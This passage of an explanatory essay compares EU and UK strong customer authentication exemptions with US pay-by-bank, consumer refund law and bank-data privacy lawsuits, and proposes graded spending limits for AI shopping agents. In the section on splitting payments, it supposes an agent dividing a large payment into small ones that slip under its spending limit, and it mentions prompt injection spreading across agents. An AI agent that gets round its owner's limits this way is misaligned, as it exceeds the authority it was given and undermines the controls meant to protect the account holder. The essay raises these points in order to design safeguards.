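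Separate approval helps most when a company starts small. It can register to view accounts and find out whether anyone wants its product. It has to raise capital and have its shareholders vetted only when it decides to move money, so its obligations grow with the harm it could do. A single licence for both services would either hold a simple budgeting app to the requirements for a payment company or set requirements too light for a payment company.

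But PSD2 separates only the kinds of approval, and it doesn't require a company that has both to keep the two services apart internally. The same staff and software may hold Ruth's reading token and her paying token. A criminal who takes over that company's computers can read whatever the app can read, and the main barrier to emptying the account is that the bank still asks Ruth to approve each payment.

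## The case for checks that rise with the risk of a payment

Banks don't put Ruth through SCA for every payment, and there is a good argument that they shouldn't. Permission to pay covers both €5 to a friend she pays every week and €5,000 to a stranger, and a check strict enough for the second payment is a nuisance when she makes the first. Too many checks may also weaken security, since someone who approves ten harmless payments a day will probably stop reading the screen. On this view, write access is too broad a category, and the check should depend on how much money is moving, to whom, and how often.

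EU law already partly matches checks to risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards for SCA and lists the exemptions. An exemption removes only the requirement to check. Ruth must still consent to the payment, and her bank may check her anyway. The list is closed. Vixio's *EBA Q&As Aim To Enhance Both Security And Usability In European Payments* reports that the EBA rejected an unwritten "emergency exemption".

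### Small payments and familiar payees

Suppose Ruth buys an e-book online for €12. Her bank may skip the check because the payment is no more than €30, as long as her earlier online payments since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Both limits count only earlier payments. Read literally, they allow up to €130 in unchecked payments if the bank applies the €100 limit, or €180 (six payments of €30) if it applies the five-payment limit.

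Contactless payments in shops have a limit of €50 each and a running limit of either €150 or five payments. The online limits are lower because a payer who isn't physically present poses a slightly higher risk, according to the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), which amends the UK version of the same rules. Fares and parking fees at unattended machines have no limit, partly because drivers who had to authenticate at a toll gate could cause queues and accidents.

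Other exemptions depend on who receives the money. Ruth can put her landlord on a list of trusted payees at her bank. She needs SCA to create or change the list, but the bank may then let her pay anyone on it any amount without SCA. She also needs SCA to set up a series of equal payments to one payee, such as €40 a month to a gym, but the later payments can go through without it. If the gym raises its price to €45, she has to authenticate again.

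Transfers of any size between Ruth's own accounts at the same bank are also exempt. An app could therefore move €200 into her savings at the end of the month without a check, unless her savings are at another bank. A separate exemption covers companies that pay through dedicated systems closed to consumers, if the authorities are satisfied that these systems are at least as secure as PSD2 requires. The European Commission added this second exemption to the EBA's draft.

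These limits are crude, since a trusted landlord can receive €5,000 without a check but a new bakery can't receive €31 without one. But Ruth can understand them, and a bank's computer can apply them without any judgment.

### How a fraud rate sets the amount

The last exemption, transaction risk analysis, does involve judgement. It lets a payment company skip SCA for an online payment of up to €500, depending on how much fraud the company has had. The EBA added this exemption after publishing a stricter draft in August 2016, as Mondaq's *PSD2 EBA dials up flexibility to achieve a more balanced approach* describes.

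The company must first analyse the payment in real time. It may not use the exemption if it finds unusual spending or behaviour, unusual information about the payer's device or software, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee. It must combine what it knows, including the customer's past spending, into a risk score for each payment.

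The company must also have a low enough fraud rate:

fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent online payments ÷ value of all online payments of the same type

The company calculates this over 90 days, separately for cards and for credit transfers (payments straight from one bank account to another). Fraud counts even if somebody later recovers the money.

Suppose a company that processes card payments for online shops handled €2.5 billion in the past 90 days, of which €2 million was fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.08%. The table gives the maximum rate for each tier, and the last column converts the card rates into the most fraud, in euros, that this company could have had over those 90 days within each tier's limit.

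| Largest payment the company may exempt | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers | Most fraud on €2.5 billion of card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €3.25 million |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €1.5 million |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €250,000 |

With a fraud rate of 0.08%, the company may exempt card payments of up to €100. To reach the €250 tier, it would have to cut fraud by a quarter, from €2 million to €1.5 million. The same fraud rate on credit transfers would not qualify for any exemption, because even the lowest tier allows only €375,000 of fraud on €2.5 billion. Pay-by-bank is normally a credit transfer, so banks must meet a much stricter fraud limit before they can make it as quick as paying by card.

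The tiers are worth money to payment companies. The Paypers' *Elavon debuts Transaction Risk Analysis to raise transaction approvals*, based on a press release from the card processor Elavon, puts the average airline payment at about €170. A processor can exempt that payment if its fraud rate is 0.06%, but not if it is 0.08%. Elavon advertised exemptions of up to €500 and said €100 to €250 was typical.

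This is a good incentive, but the rate is imprecise because it combines checked and unchecked payments. Suppose €500 million of the processor's payments went through unchecked and €1 million of that was fraud, a rate of 0.2%. The other €2 billion was checked and also included €1 million of fraud, a rate of 0.05%. The overall rate is still 0.08%, so the company keeps its €100 tier even though its unchecked payments alone would fail the test. Companies must record fraud under each exemption separately, so a regulator can ask for the breakdown, but it doesn't affect the tier.

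The exemption also does not depend on the fraud record of the shop where Ruth is buying. Mangopay's *PSD2 SCA exemptions* quotes an EBA statement that a processor may reserve the exemption for shops with little fraud, but must still calculate the fraud rate on all its own payments.

### Who skips the check, and who pays for it

A card payment involves at least two payment companies, the shop's processor and Ruth's bank. Either can propose to skip SCA based on its own fraud rate, regardless of the other's. But under the EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, Ruth's bank makes the final decision. If the shop's processor wants to skip SCA, the bank may agree, check Ruth anyway, or decline the payment if a check isn't technically possible.

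The bank has a reason to be wary of accepting a processor's exemption. Under the EBA's *Transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, the bank and the processor must each count a fraudulent payment in their own fraud rates, even if only the other one chose to skip the check. The person who put the question to the EBA objected that this would punish banks for accepting the exemption and encourage them to refuse it. The objection is fair, though a bank that could have stopped a payment and didn't should probably have some of the fraud counted in its rate.

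If Ruth's bank skips SCA, for example to make paying more convenient, PSD2 makes the bank bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. This applies even if she had taped her PIN to her phone.

How the two companies should divide the loss has been less clear. According to the question behind the EBA's *Liability for fraud when SCA exemption used*, neither PSD2 nor the technical standards settled this. The PSR would settle it. Under the Council of the European Union's text, Ruth would bear no loss if either company applied an exemption, and a shop's processor that applied one would have to compensate her bank for any resulting loss. The company that decided to take the risk would therefore bear the loss, although the fraud may still count against both companies.

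### New tiers in the EU and the UK

The PSR would keep graded checks but reconsider all the thresholds, so the €30 and €500 limits may change. The EBA would have one year from the regulation's entry into force to draft new exemptions based on fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of a payment, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. It would have to weigh fraud against convenience, especially for small payments.

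In a larger change, the PSR would make the risk analysis behind the tiers mandatory for every payment, including those Ruth has approved with SCA. Her bank would have to screen each payment for signs of fraud before carrying it out, and the payee's bank would have to do so before releasing the money. If Ruth's bank couldn't show her that both had done this, it would have to refund her.

The PSR also changes the repeated check for viewing account data. Ruth's bank would authenticate her only the first time she used a particular budgeting app, unless it had reason to suspect fraud. After that, if she opened her data 180 days or more after her last check, the app would have to check her again, using its own method or the bank's. By default, a payment made by holding a phone to a shop's terminal would need dynamic linking or an equally strong safeguard if the phone used the internet to authenticate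 her.

The UK is moving further from fixed limits. Until March 2026, its contactless exemption was capped at £100 per payment and a running limit of £300 or five payments. The FCA replaced these limits with the single condition that the payment company identifies the payment as posing "a low level of risk". The purpose was to let companies with strong controls set higher limits, as Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits* explains. The company must judge the risk reasonably and may consider factors beyond the minimum list, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document* (2026).

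The FCA expected little extra fraud, mainly because payment companies have to refund unauthorised payments and so have a strong incentive to prevent them, as Hogan Lovells' *Payments and the UK government's pro-growth agenda* reports. The FCA's handbook still ties risk analysis for online payments to fraud rates and maximum amounts, but that may change too. The government found that SCA had reduced fraud but burdened customers. A&O Shearman's *UK modernising payment services regulation* reports that the government has committed to revoking the authentication provisions in the Payment Services Regulations. The FCA would then write rules that focus more on results.

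The British approach should produce better decisions if banks can recognise risky payments. A £150 weekly shop at Ruth's usual supermarket is surely safer than a £90 payment in a town she has never visited, yet the old limits allowed only the second. However, the British approach is harder to verify than a fixed limit. Ruth could check whether her bank had let through more than £100, but she can't tell whether its risk score was reasonable. The bank's incentive to judge risk well also depends on the strength of the refund rule, which is weakest when a fraudster persuades her to approve the payment herself.

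### Graded limits for an AI agent

An AI agent that shops for Ruth could work under similar tiers. Suppose her bank lets it spend up to €30 at a time and €100 in total before it has to ask her again. It may pay her usual grocer up to €80, but it needs her approval for any new payee. The limits rise if it makes no mistakes for several months and fall if it makes some. The agent can then make some payments on its own without having free rein over her account.

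Some details of the European rules are worth copying along with the numbers. The bank applies the limits, so an agent that misreads its instructions still can't exceed them. Ruth needs SCA to add a trusted payee, and the agent should not be able to pass that check for her. SCA already fits this requirement, because its methods are "strongly tied to a person", as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in an article on AI payment agents. Whoever decides to skip a check should bear any resulting loss, since otherwise a developer could set generous limits at the customer's expense.

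Copying the trusted-payee exemption unchanged would be a mistake because it has no maximum amount. A person who pays her landlord €9,000 instead of €900 will often notice the extra zero, but an agent might not, so payments to even a familiar payee need a cap.

Banks would need to adapt their risk scores for agents, because the scores compare a payment with the customer's normal habits, devices and locations. An agent may run in a distant data centre and buy things at four in the morning, which would be alarming for Ruth but normal for the agent. The bank would have to know that an agent was acting and learn what that agent usually does.

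### Splitting a large payment into small ones

A payer can get around any limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into small ones. If an agent may spend €100 without asking, it can pay a €1,000 bill in ten parts. It may do this without intending to evade the limit, because it finds that smaller payments go through.

The exemptions for small online payments and contactless payments have running limits for this reason, but the exemption for transaction risk analysis has none. Ten payments of €100 could each qualify for it, and the bank would have to notice from the pattern that something was wrong. The running limits restart whenever Ruth passes a check, so a thief making small payments gets a new allowance each time she authenticates a payment of her own.

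The protection a limit gives also depends on what the bank applies it to. In 2018, Finextra's *Quo vadis PSD2 RTS* pointed out that one card account can have a plastic card and several virtual copies in phone wallets, and asked whether the limits applied to the account or to each copy. If each copy had its own limit, a thief could use the full limit four times on an account with a plastic card and copies on three phones.

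Splitting payments across banks is harder to stop because each bank sees only its own part. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says shared fraud data is needed to find patterns that no single payment company can see, and considers it the PSR's most important but also most fragile innovation. The PSR would require companies to exchange this data only when they have objective reasons to suspect a customer of fraud, and ten ordinary-looking payments from ten accounts may never give any of the banks such a reason.

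Exempt steps can also combine to increase a loss. Someone who has broken into Ruth's account could move all her savings into her current account without a check, because both accounts are hers. She loses nothing in that transfer, but the thief can then steal more with the next payment. For an agent, the remedy is a limit on total payments over a fixed period, across all its accounts and payment methods, that doesn't reset when Ruth approves something unrelated. Enforcing that limit requires someone who can see all those payments, and at present often nobody can.

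### Fraud figures that arrive late

A limit based on past fraud also takes effect slowly. Suppose a bank's fraud rate jumps in January. The bank must report to its regulator as soon as a calculated rate exceeds the maximum, but it loses the exemption only after two consecutive quarters above the maximum, around July. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the maximum.

Even those figures may be too low at first, because Ruth has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. Vixio's *EBA's Latest Q&As Offer Increased Clarity On PSD2 Implementation* reports that a payment company which discovers fraud after a quarter has ended must reassess that quarter's rate and, if necessary, tell its regulator. Auditors also examine the figures every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that. These checks make the figures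 more accurate but don't make them available sooner, so real-time analysis has to stop new kinds of fraud in the meantime.

An AI agent's developer may replace the underlying model overnight, and a record built over half a year would then describe software that Ruth no longer uses. A sensible rule would lower the limits after each major update until the new version had its own record.

That record could take years to build. If an agent has made *n* payments without a failure, and failures are independent, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. It would need about 2,300 such payments to show a rate below 0.13%, the loosest limit for cards, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 0.01%. An agent that makes ten payments a week would take more than four years to reach the first figure and almost 58 to reach the second. The comparison with the EU rates is rough, because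 they measure the value of payments rather than their number.

A developer could pool the records of thousands of customers' agents, as banks do with their customers' payments. But those agents may all run on the same model, in which case their failures wouldn't be independent. A prompt injection that works on one agent will probably work on many, and the pooled records won't include any evidence of an injection that nobody has tried yet.

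### Actions without a price

Nearly all the payment tiers depend on an amount of money, but many actions don't involve one. If Ruth changes the phone number on her account, no money moves, but a thief who changes it may receive her security codes. PSD2 requires SCA for any remote action that may carry a risk of payment fraud or other abuse. The PSR text gives examples, including raising a spending limit, changing a password and changing contact details. The current exemptions have no low-risk tier for such changes, so Ruth has to authenticate no matter how good her bank's fraud record is.

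Viewing an account involves no payment amount that could indicate risk, so the rules use time instead. Between the checks required every 180 days, the exemption lets a service see only the last 90 days of transactions without a new check. But a transaction's age is a poor measure of the harm that revealing it could do. A payment to a clinic last week may reveal far more about a customer than a supermarket bill from two years ago, yet only the supermarket bill falls outside the exemption.

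An agent with access to Ruth's email and files could also send her landlord notice that she is moving out, delete her photos or forward a private letter. A designer can consider whether an action is reversible and whom it affects, and can let the agent archive messages freely but not delete them. But a running limit can't add up the harm from ten embarrassing emails as it adds up payments, and without an agreed measure of failure, the designer can't calculate a failure rate to compare with a maximum. The incentive the FCA relies on is also missing, because no bank has to compensate Ruth when the agent discloses a secret. For actions like these, the better model is the rule for raising a spending limit, which requires Ruth's approval every time.

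## The case against a special licence, and pay-by-bank in the United States

The United States has no federal licence for viewing someone else's bank account or for starting a payment from it. Yet American shops and billers take payments directly from customers' accounts, under a payment network's rules, contracts with banks, and a 1978 federal consumer law. That is the best evidence for the view that Europe's special licences are unnecessary.

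On this view, a customer mainly needs somebody solvent who will refund her and who has a reason to keep bad companies out. A European licence does only part of this, because a new PISP may have too little capital and insurance to repay banks after a large failure. An American company can't put payments into the main bank network unless a bank sponsors it, and the sponsor is liable for every payment that a customer didn't authorise. The sponsor chose the company, can inspect its business, and loses money if it chose badly. Consumer law protects the customer whoever started the payment, so no regulator has to decide in advance what each kind of company may do.

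### Buying shoes with an account number

Most American pay-by-bank purchases go through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network that moves payments between banks in batches and also carries wages, rent and bills. Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, counted 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion in 2025 (*2025 ACH Network Volume and Value*, 2026). Of these, 19.6 billion were debits, in which the recipient's bank pulls money from the payer's account. By contrast, when Ruth bought shoes in the UK, her bank pushed the £60 to the seller after she approved it.

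Suppose Ruth now lives and banks in Chicago and wants to buy shoes that cost $60. *Pay-by-Bank and the Merchant Payments Use Case*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Hwang, 2025), describes how such a purchase usually begins. Ruth chooses pay-by-bank at the checkout and picks her bank from a list. The checkout sends her to the bank, where she logs in and agrees to let an aggregator see her account details. An aggregator, such as Plaid, is a company that connects shops and apps to many banks. It never sees her password if the bank has an API, but otherwise it may use screen scraping, as Sofort did.

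The aggregator reads Ruth's account number and her routing number, which identifies her bank, and may check that she has $60. Ruth authorises the shop to take the money. The shop, or a payment company working for it, passes the numbers and the amount to the bank that sponsors it, known as the originating bank. That bank sends a $60 debit through the network to Ruth's bank.

Ruth's bank then pays the debit or returns it, for instance if the account is closed or doesn't have enough money. In 2025 Walmart told customers who paid from a bank account to allow up to five business days for the withdrawal. Faster batches are becoming more common, though. PYMNTS's *Same Day ACH Volume Jumps 37%* (2026) reports 470.4 million same-day payments in the third quarter of 2026.

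Ruth's bank never has to ask her about the $60. It checked her identity before it released her account number, but the debit arrives later and by another route. Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2014* (2014) explains that the customer's bank has no relationship with the shop and no information to judge whether the customer authorised a debit. It has to accept the debit and rely on the originating bank's promise that she authorised it.

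### When reading is enough to take money

The two numbers that the aggregator read are therefore enough to take money. A dishonest shop with a sponsoring bank could use them again to take $600 without Ruth's password, phone or fingerprint. The law requires her authorisation, but her bank's systems don't check for it. The numbers aren't secret, since they appear on every cheque she writes.

The European distinction between viewing and paying therefore doesn't fit the American system. A token with the "accounts" label in the UK's API can't move money, but an American app with permission only to view account details may obtain everything it needs to debit the account.

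Europe has direct debits too, so the contrast isn't absolute. A business can collect one with an account number and the customer's mandate, and PSD2 doesn't count the account number as sensitive payment data when an AISP or PISP uses it. But a PISP's order still normally needs Ruth's approval at her bank.

The designer of an AI agent could face the same problem. An agent with permission only to read Ruth's account could still copy the two numbers into a checkout form and buy something. Before calling a permission read-only, the designer has to check whether any of the data would also let the agent act.

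Some large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, deal with this by giving the aggregator a tokenised account number, a substitute that differs for each connection. If a thief steals the shop's records, Ruth's bank can cancel that number without closing her account, and can tell where the leak came from. The federal rule on personal financial data, issued in 2024 and soon challenged in court, would let banks supply such a number instead of the real one. But the substitute still works for debits, and nothing in it limits them to $60. And if Ruth disconnects an app and her bank cancels the number, a rent payment that relies on it will come back unpaid.

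### What takes the place of a licence

When a business first uses an account number for an internet debit, Nacha's rules require it to check that the account is open and accepts ACH payments. The business need not check who owns the account, according to Nacha's *Supplementing Fraud Detection Standards for WEB Debits*. It can send a test message or a tiny payment and treat the lack of a rejection as confirmation. A thief who typed Ruth's numbers into a form could pass that test. An aggregator offers a much better test because somebody had to log in to the account, so read access both enables pay-by-bank in the United States and makes it safer.

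The originating bank carries most of the responsibility. It must have a contract with each company whose debits it sends, or with an intermediary that has one, and it guarantees that the customer authorised each debit. If she didn't, the originating bank must take the debit back, compensate her bank for any loss and pay it a fee under a rule set out in Nacha's *Improving ACH Network Quality*. Nacha may also fine the originating bank. Federal banking regulators tell originating banks to investigate new clients and watch for unusual numbers of returned debits.

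Nacha sets limits on those returns, which Nacha's *How to Calculate Unauthorized Return Rate Threshold* (2025) measures over 60 days or two calendar months:

| Debits that banks return | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| As unauthorised | 0.5% | The originating bank must bring the rate down |
| For account errors, such as a wrong number | 3% | Nacha may open an inquiry |
| For any reason | 15% | Nacha may open an inquiry |

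A shop that sends 40,000 debits in two months reaches the first limit, 0.5%, with 200 unauthorised returns. Payment companies can set stricter limits for their own clients, and Plaid sets its overall limit at 12%. Nacha's 0.5% limit can't be used to compare fraud in the US with fraud in the EU, where a bank loses every risk-analysis exemption for credit transfers if its fraud rate exceeds 0.015%. The EU measures the value of fraud, while Nacha counts returned debits, including those from customers who forgot what they had agreed to.

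Sponsorship has failed before. In 2013 online payday lenders drew criticism for how they used ACH to debit borrowers' accounts. Nacha responded by cutting the limit on unauthorised returns from 1% to 0.5% from September 2015. It also spelled out that a company whose debit bounces for lack of money may retry it twice, but may not disguise the retry with a new name or a slightly different amount. A PaymentsFirst document describes real cases of companies breaking Nacha's rules, along with the fines.

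Nearly every state requires a money transmitter licence from companies that take in money from one person to pay another. A payment company that collects Ruth's $60 and pays the shop later may need one in each state where it has customers, unless an exemption applies. A company that only reads her account number and passes on an instruction never holds the money, so it often doesn't need this licence. EU law made the same distinction before PSD2.

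### A disputed debit of $200

Suppose a thief copies Ruth's account number from the shop's records and pulls $200 from her account through a company with a careless sponsor. The debit settles on Monday 2 March 2026. Ruth's bank sends her a statement on 31 March, and she phones the bank on Monday 6 April.

Regulation E, the federal rules that implement the 1978 law, determines how much of the $200 she can lose. If a thief had used her stolen card, she could have lost up to $50, or up to $500 if she waited more than two business days after learning of the theft to report it. Those amounts don't apply to a debit made with only an account number. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, she owes nothing if she reports the debit within 60 days of the statement. If she reports it later, she may be liable for any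 further debits made between day 60 and her call.

Unlike PSD2, Regulation E doesn't let a bank charge Ruth more because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

The bank must begin investigating promptly and has 10 business days, until 20 April, to finish. It can take 45 calendar days, until 21 May, if it credits Ruth with the disputed money in the meantime (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). The bank has to prove that she authorised the debit. If it concludes that it can't, it must correct the error within one business day. So Ruth may wait two weeks for money that an EU bank would normally have to refund by the next business day.

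To return the debit, the bank needs Ruth's signed statement that she didn't authorise it. Nacha requires the return to reach the originating bank by the opening of business on the banking day after the 60th day from settlement, which is 4 May. The originating bank then returns the $200 and tries to recover it from its client. If the client has vanished, the originating bank bears the loss.

The two 60-day periods start at different points, Nacha's at settlement and Regulation E's with the statement. Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It?* warns banks to keep track of both. If Ruth had phoned on 20 May, her bank would still have owed her a refund but would have been too late to return the debit. It would have had to claim instead against the originating bank for breach of that bank's guarantee.

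The same return process covers some debits that Ruth did agree to. If the shop takes her money earlier than she authorised, Nacha treats the debit as unauthorised. If a phone alert shows her a pending debit she doesn't recognise, a rule change described by Nacha lets her sign the statement before the money leaves her account.

### Payments the customer sends herself

Two newer American networks, RTP and FedNow, carry instant payments that only the payer's bank can send. A company owned by large banks has run RTP since 2017, and the Federal Reserve opened FedNow in July 2023. A thief who knows only Ruth's account number can't use either network to take her money. A shop can send her a request for payment, which she approves at her bank. This is much closer to the European model, and it works without a European licence.

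The drawback is that instant payments are generally final. If a thief logs in as Ruth and sends $200, Regulation E still protects her, because someone else started the transfer without her authority. But if a fraudster persuades her to send the $200 herself, she generally has no right to a refund under the regulation, because the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorized transfer as one started by someone other than the customer. ACH debits are easier to misuse, but banks have a routine way to return them.

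Few US shoppers pay by bank so far. Digital Transactions (2025) reported that RTP had a record day on 3 October 2025, with 1.8 million payments worth $5.2 billion. ACH averaged nearly 141 million payments a day that year. *U.S. merchants paid a record $198 billion in card fees in 2025*, from the vendor Nuvei, says that businesses use RTP and FedNow mainly to pay money out. *Pay by bank year in review*, from another vendor, Aeropay, is more upbeat and says that shops became able to take instant payments over RTP in 2025.

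### Who uses it, and what shops save

Nobody seems to publish a good count of American pay-by-bank purchases. The nearest category is internet ACH payments, which numbered 3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.6% from a year earlier, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Banner Quarter for ACH Transactions* (2026). That category includes payments other than purchases, so it greatly overstates use at checkouts. In a 2024 survey that Hwang cites, about 11% of adults had made an open banking payment in the past year. PYMNTS puts the share who had paid retail or online merchants this way at about 2%.

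Still, the companies involved are large. Sweden's Trustly handles payments in the US for eBay, Netflix, Spotify and Verizon. JPMorgan and Mastercard offer a joint service aimed mainly at recurring bills such as rent and utilities. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found in July 2026 that pay-by-bank was growing online, especially for bills, but had not yet reached physical shops.

Shops want pay-by-bank because credit card fees average 1.5% to 3% of the price, or between 90 cents and $1.80 on a $60 sale. CMSPI's *State of the Industry Report* (2025) puts the median cost of an ACH payment at 26 to 50 cents, which would save the shop roughly 45% to 85% of the card fee on that sale. On a $10 sale, the card fee is only 15 to 30 cents, so the saving may disappear. The aggregator and the payment company also charge fees, so Hwang warns against blanket claims of large savings.

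### What private rules leave out

One objection to the American system is that its main safeguards are private. Ruth never signed Nacha's rules and has no say in them. Defenders can reply that Regulation E gives her rights against her own bank that no contract or network rule can take away. For unauthorised debits this is a strong reply, provided that banks obey the law. *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, lists error resolution among the violations that Federal Reserve examiners found most often. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, from the same publication, describes banks telling customers to try the merchant first or file a police report.

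The outside company's duties are less clear. It counts as a financial institution under Regulation E if it holds customers' money, or if it agrees to provide transfers and issues a card, code or similar means of access. Hwang found that some pay-by-bank services don't tell customers whether to take a dispute to the bank, the provider or the shop, and that all three try to shift liability to one another.

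Regulation E also doesn't help much if Ruth authorised the $60 and the shoes never arrive. Card networks would let her dispute the charge. In *The rise of agentic AI payments*, Simcox, who works for a payment company, calls the lack of such protection the catch in payments from bank accounts. The industry usually answers that a bank login prevents much of the fraud behind card disputes. That is plausible for stolen cards, but a login doesn't help when a shop keeps the money and sends nothing. A special licence wouldn't fix this either, since PSD2 gives European customers no general right to a refund for missing goods.

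A more serious weakness is dependence on banks' goodwill. An aggregator needs data from banks that earn money from the cards it competes with, much as Sofort needed logins from banks that had launched Giropay. In 2025 JPMorgan proposed charging for access to customers' account data, a charge that Simcox says EU law would forbid. The banks have a fair point that they pay to build and secure the connections. But European law requires banks to give access, and a country could impose the same duty without copying the two licences, though it would still need some way to decide which companies qualify.

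Sponsorship can't do that for companies that only read accounts. A company needs an originating bank to pull money, but not to look at Ruth's transactions. If it leaks her account number and a thief uses it, she gets the $200 back under Regulation E. But if it leaks the rest of her history, there is no debit for a bank to return under the ACH rules, and no sponsor loses money.

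## The case that read-only access does harm of its own

Suppose Ruth's bank statement for one month shows her salary, a payment to a fertility clinic, her trade union dues, a gift to a mosque and half the rent from someone called Daniel. A reader learns what she earns and something about her health, politics, religion and home life. If later statements show that her salary stopped in March and a state benefit started in April, she has probably lost her job.

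The privacy argument against treating read access as the low-risk permission is that information from Ruth's account can hurt her even if no money leaves it. A lender could use it to charge her more, or a violent former partner could use it to find out where she now buys groceries. Read access also exposes people who never agreed to it. Daniel didn't install Ruth's budgeting app, but the app has his name, what he pays towards the rent and the dates when he paid late. PSD2 has lighter requirements for companies that only view accounts because they can't lose customers' money, which on this argument is the wrong way to measure the risk.

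### The Plaid lawsuit

In 2020, users of payment apps such as Venmo made this argument when they sued Plaid, the aggregator that linked the apps to the users' bank accounts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021) sets out their allegations.

According to the users, Plaid showed them login screens with their bank's logo and colours, so they thought they were giving their passwords to the bank. They said Plaid then used the passwords to collect everything the bank would release, whether or not the app needed it. They put the average at 3,700 transactions per person, mapped to 1,750 places, and said Plaid updated its copy every few hours. They also alleged that it collected information about joint account holders and the accounts of users' children, and that it sold the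 data. Bloomberg Law's *Plaid's $58 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Approval* (2021) reports that Plaid denied selling consumer data.

At that stage, the court had to assume the allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to a legal claim. Plaid argued the users had suffered only hypothetical harm. The court disagreed, because losing control of sensitive information is a real injury even if no further harm follows. The claims for invasion of privacy, deceit, phishing and unjust enrichment could continue.

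Claims that depended on lost money failed. California's unfair competition law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the users had paid Plaid nothing. The federal anti-hacking law requires losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and the court held that the value of someone's personal information doesn't count towards that amount. The users also argued that they might have lost their right to a refund, since a bank could treat sharing a password as permission to make transfers. The court called this speculative because the users hadn't alleged that any bank had refused a refund.

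No court decided whether Plaid had done what the users alleged. The two sides accepted a mediator's proposal in June 2021, and the court gave final approval in July 2022. Plaid agreed to pay $58 million, according to the same court's *In re Plaid Inc. Privacy Litigation* (2022). The settlement covered about 98 million people, an average of 59 cents each, but 1.28% of them filed a claim, which raised the estimated payment to about $31.50 per claimant. The lawyers received $11 million (Daily Journal, *$58M deal settles class privacy claims against fintech firm Plaid*, 2022).

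Plaid also agreed to store less data, explain its practices more clearly, and delete transaction histories where it could reasonably determine that no app the user connected had asked for them. The deletion term suggests that Plaid held such histories, though it isn't an admission.

The low number of claims is weak evidence that people don't much mind being watched, because many people ignore emails about settlements, and one man told the court he had found his in the junk folder.

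### The Yodlee lawsuit

The case against Yodlee, another American aggregator, was more directly about selling data. In August 2020, Deborah Wesch sued Yodlee and its parent company, Envestnet. She had linked her PNC bank account to PayPal through a Yodlee portal and said nobody had told her that Yodlee was involved. Her *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Wesch, 2020) describes aggregators as collecting data and repackaging it for advertisers, investors and researchers. She alleged that Yodlee secretly collected and sold the banking data of tens of millions of people.

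ThinkAdvisor's *Envestnet, Yodlee Sued Over Consumer Data Collection* (2020) reports that Envestnet called the claims baseless. The companies argued in court that users had consented, that the data they sold was anonymised, and that selling it caused no tangible injury, according to the timeline in Law360's *Clark v. Yodlee, Inc. et al*. In February 2021, the judge let the main privacy claims proceed, as in the Plaid case.

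The case then weakened in September 2024, when the judge refused to let the plaintiffs represent other users because there was no evidence that Yodlee had collected transaction data from any of them. This data was the only basis for the damages they sought, according to Song (2024) in *California federal court denies class certification in data privacy case*. The ruling had little to do with whether selling such data is wrong. Song's law firm represented Yodlee, but the reasons Song gives are consistent with Law360's report of the hearing, where the judge called the idea of the stored data "creepy" but doubted that the plaintiffs could sue over its sale.

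In January 2025, the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims. Two of the five remaining plaintiffs had used Yodlee's service only after they sued. The other three lost their claims for phishing and unjust enrichment. Inside Class Actions' *California federal court grants summary judgment on most claims* (2025), also from Yodlee's lawyers, reports that the only question left for a jury was whether Yodlee had invaded the three plaintiffs' privacy by storing their bank login details. The case was still open on 5 March 2025, when the judge ruled on which parts of several filings should stay secret.

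So the court did not find that Yodlee had sold these people's transactions, and did not decide whether selling other people's would be lawful. But the case shows how hard it is for customers to know whether they have a complaint. Ruth can see on her statement if someone takes $200 from her account, but she has no record to check if someone sells a copy of that statement.

### Finding one person among 1.1 million

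Yodlee said in its defence that it sold only anonymised data. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) tested how anonymous a list of purchases can be, using three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people in one developed country. The records had no names or account numbers. They showed the day, shop and price of each purchase, across 10,000 shops.

Suppose a colleague knows that Ruth went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant the next day. If only one person in the data did both, the colleague has found Ruth's record and can read all her other purchases. The researchers measured how often this would work with *p* known purchases, chosen at random:

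unicity = people whose *p* purchases match nobody else's ÷ all people in the data

Knowing only the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people in the data. Knowing the approximate price as well raised the likelihood of singling someone out by 22% on average.

Blurring the data gave only limited protection. The researchers replaced each shop with a group of 350 nearby shops, each day with a 15-day period, and each price with a range. Knowing four purchases was then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but knowing ten was enough for more than 80%. Without this blurring, four purchases were enough to single out 93% of women and 89% of men, and 93% of people with high incomes compared with 88% of those with low incomes. *Unique in the shopping mall* links both differences mainly to how people divide their time between shops.

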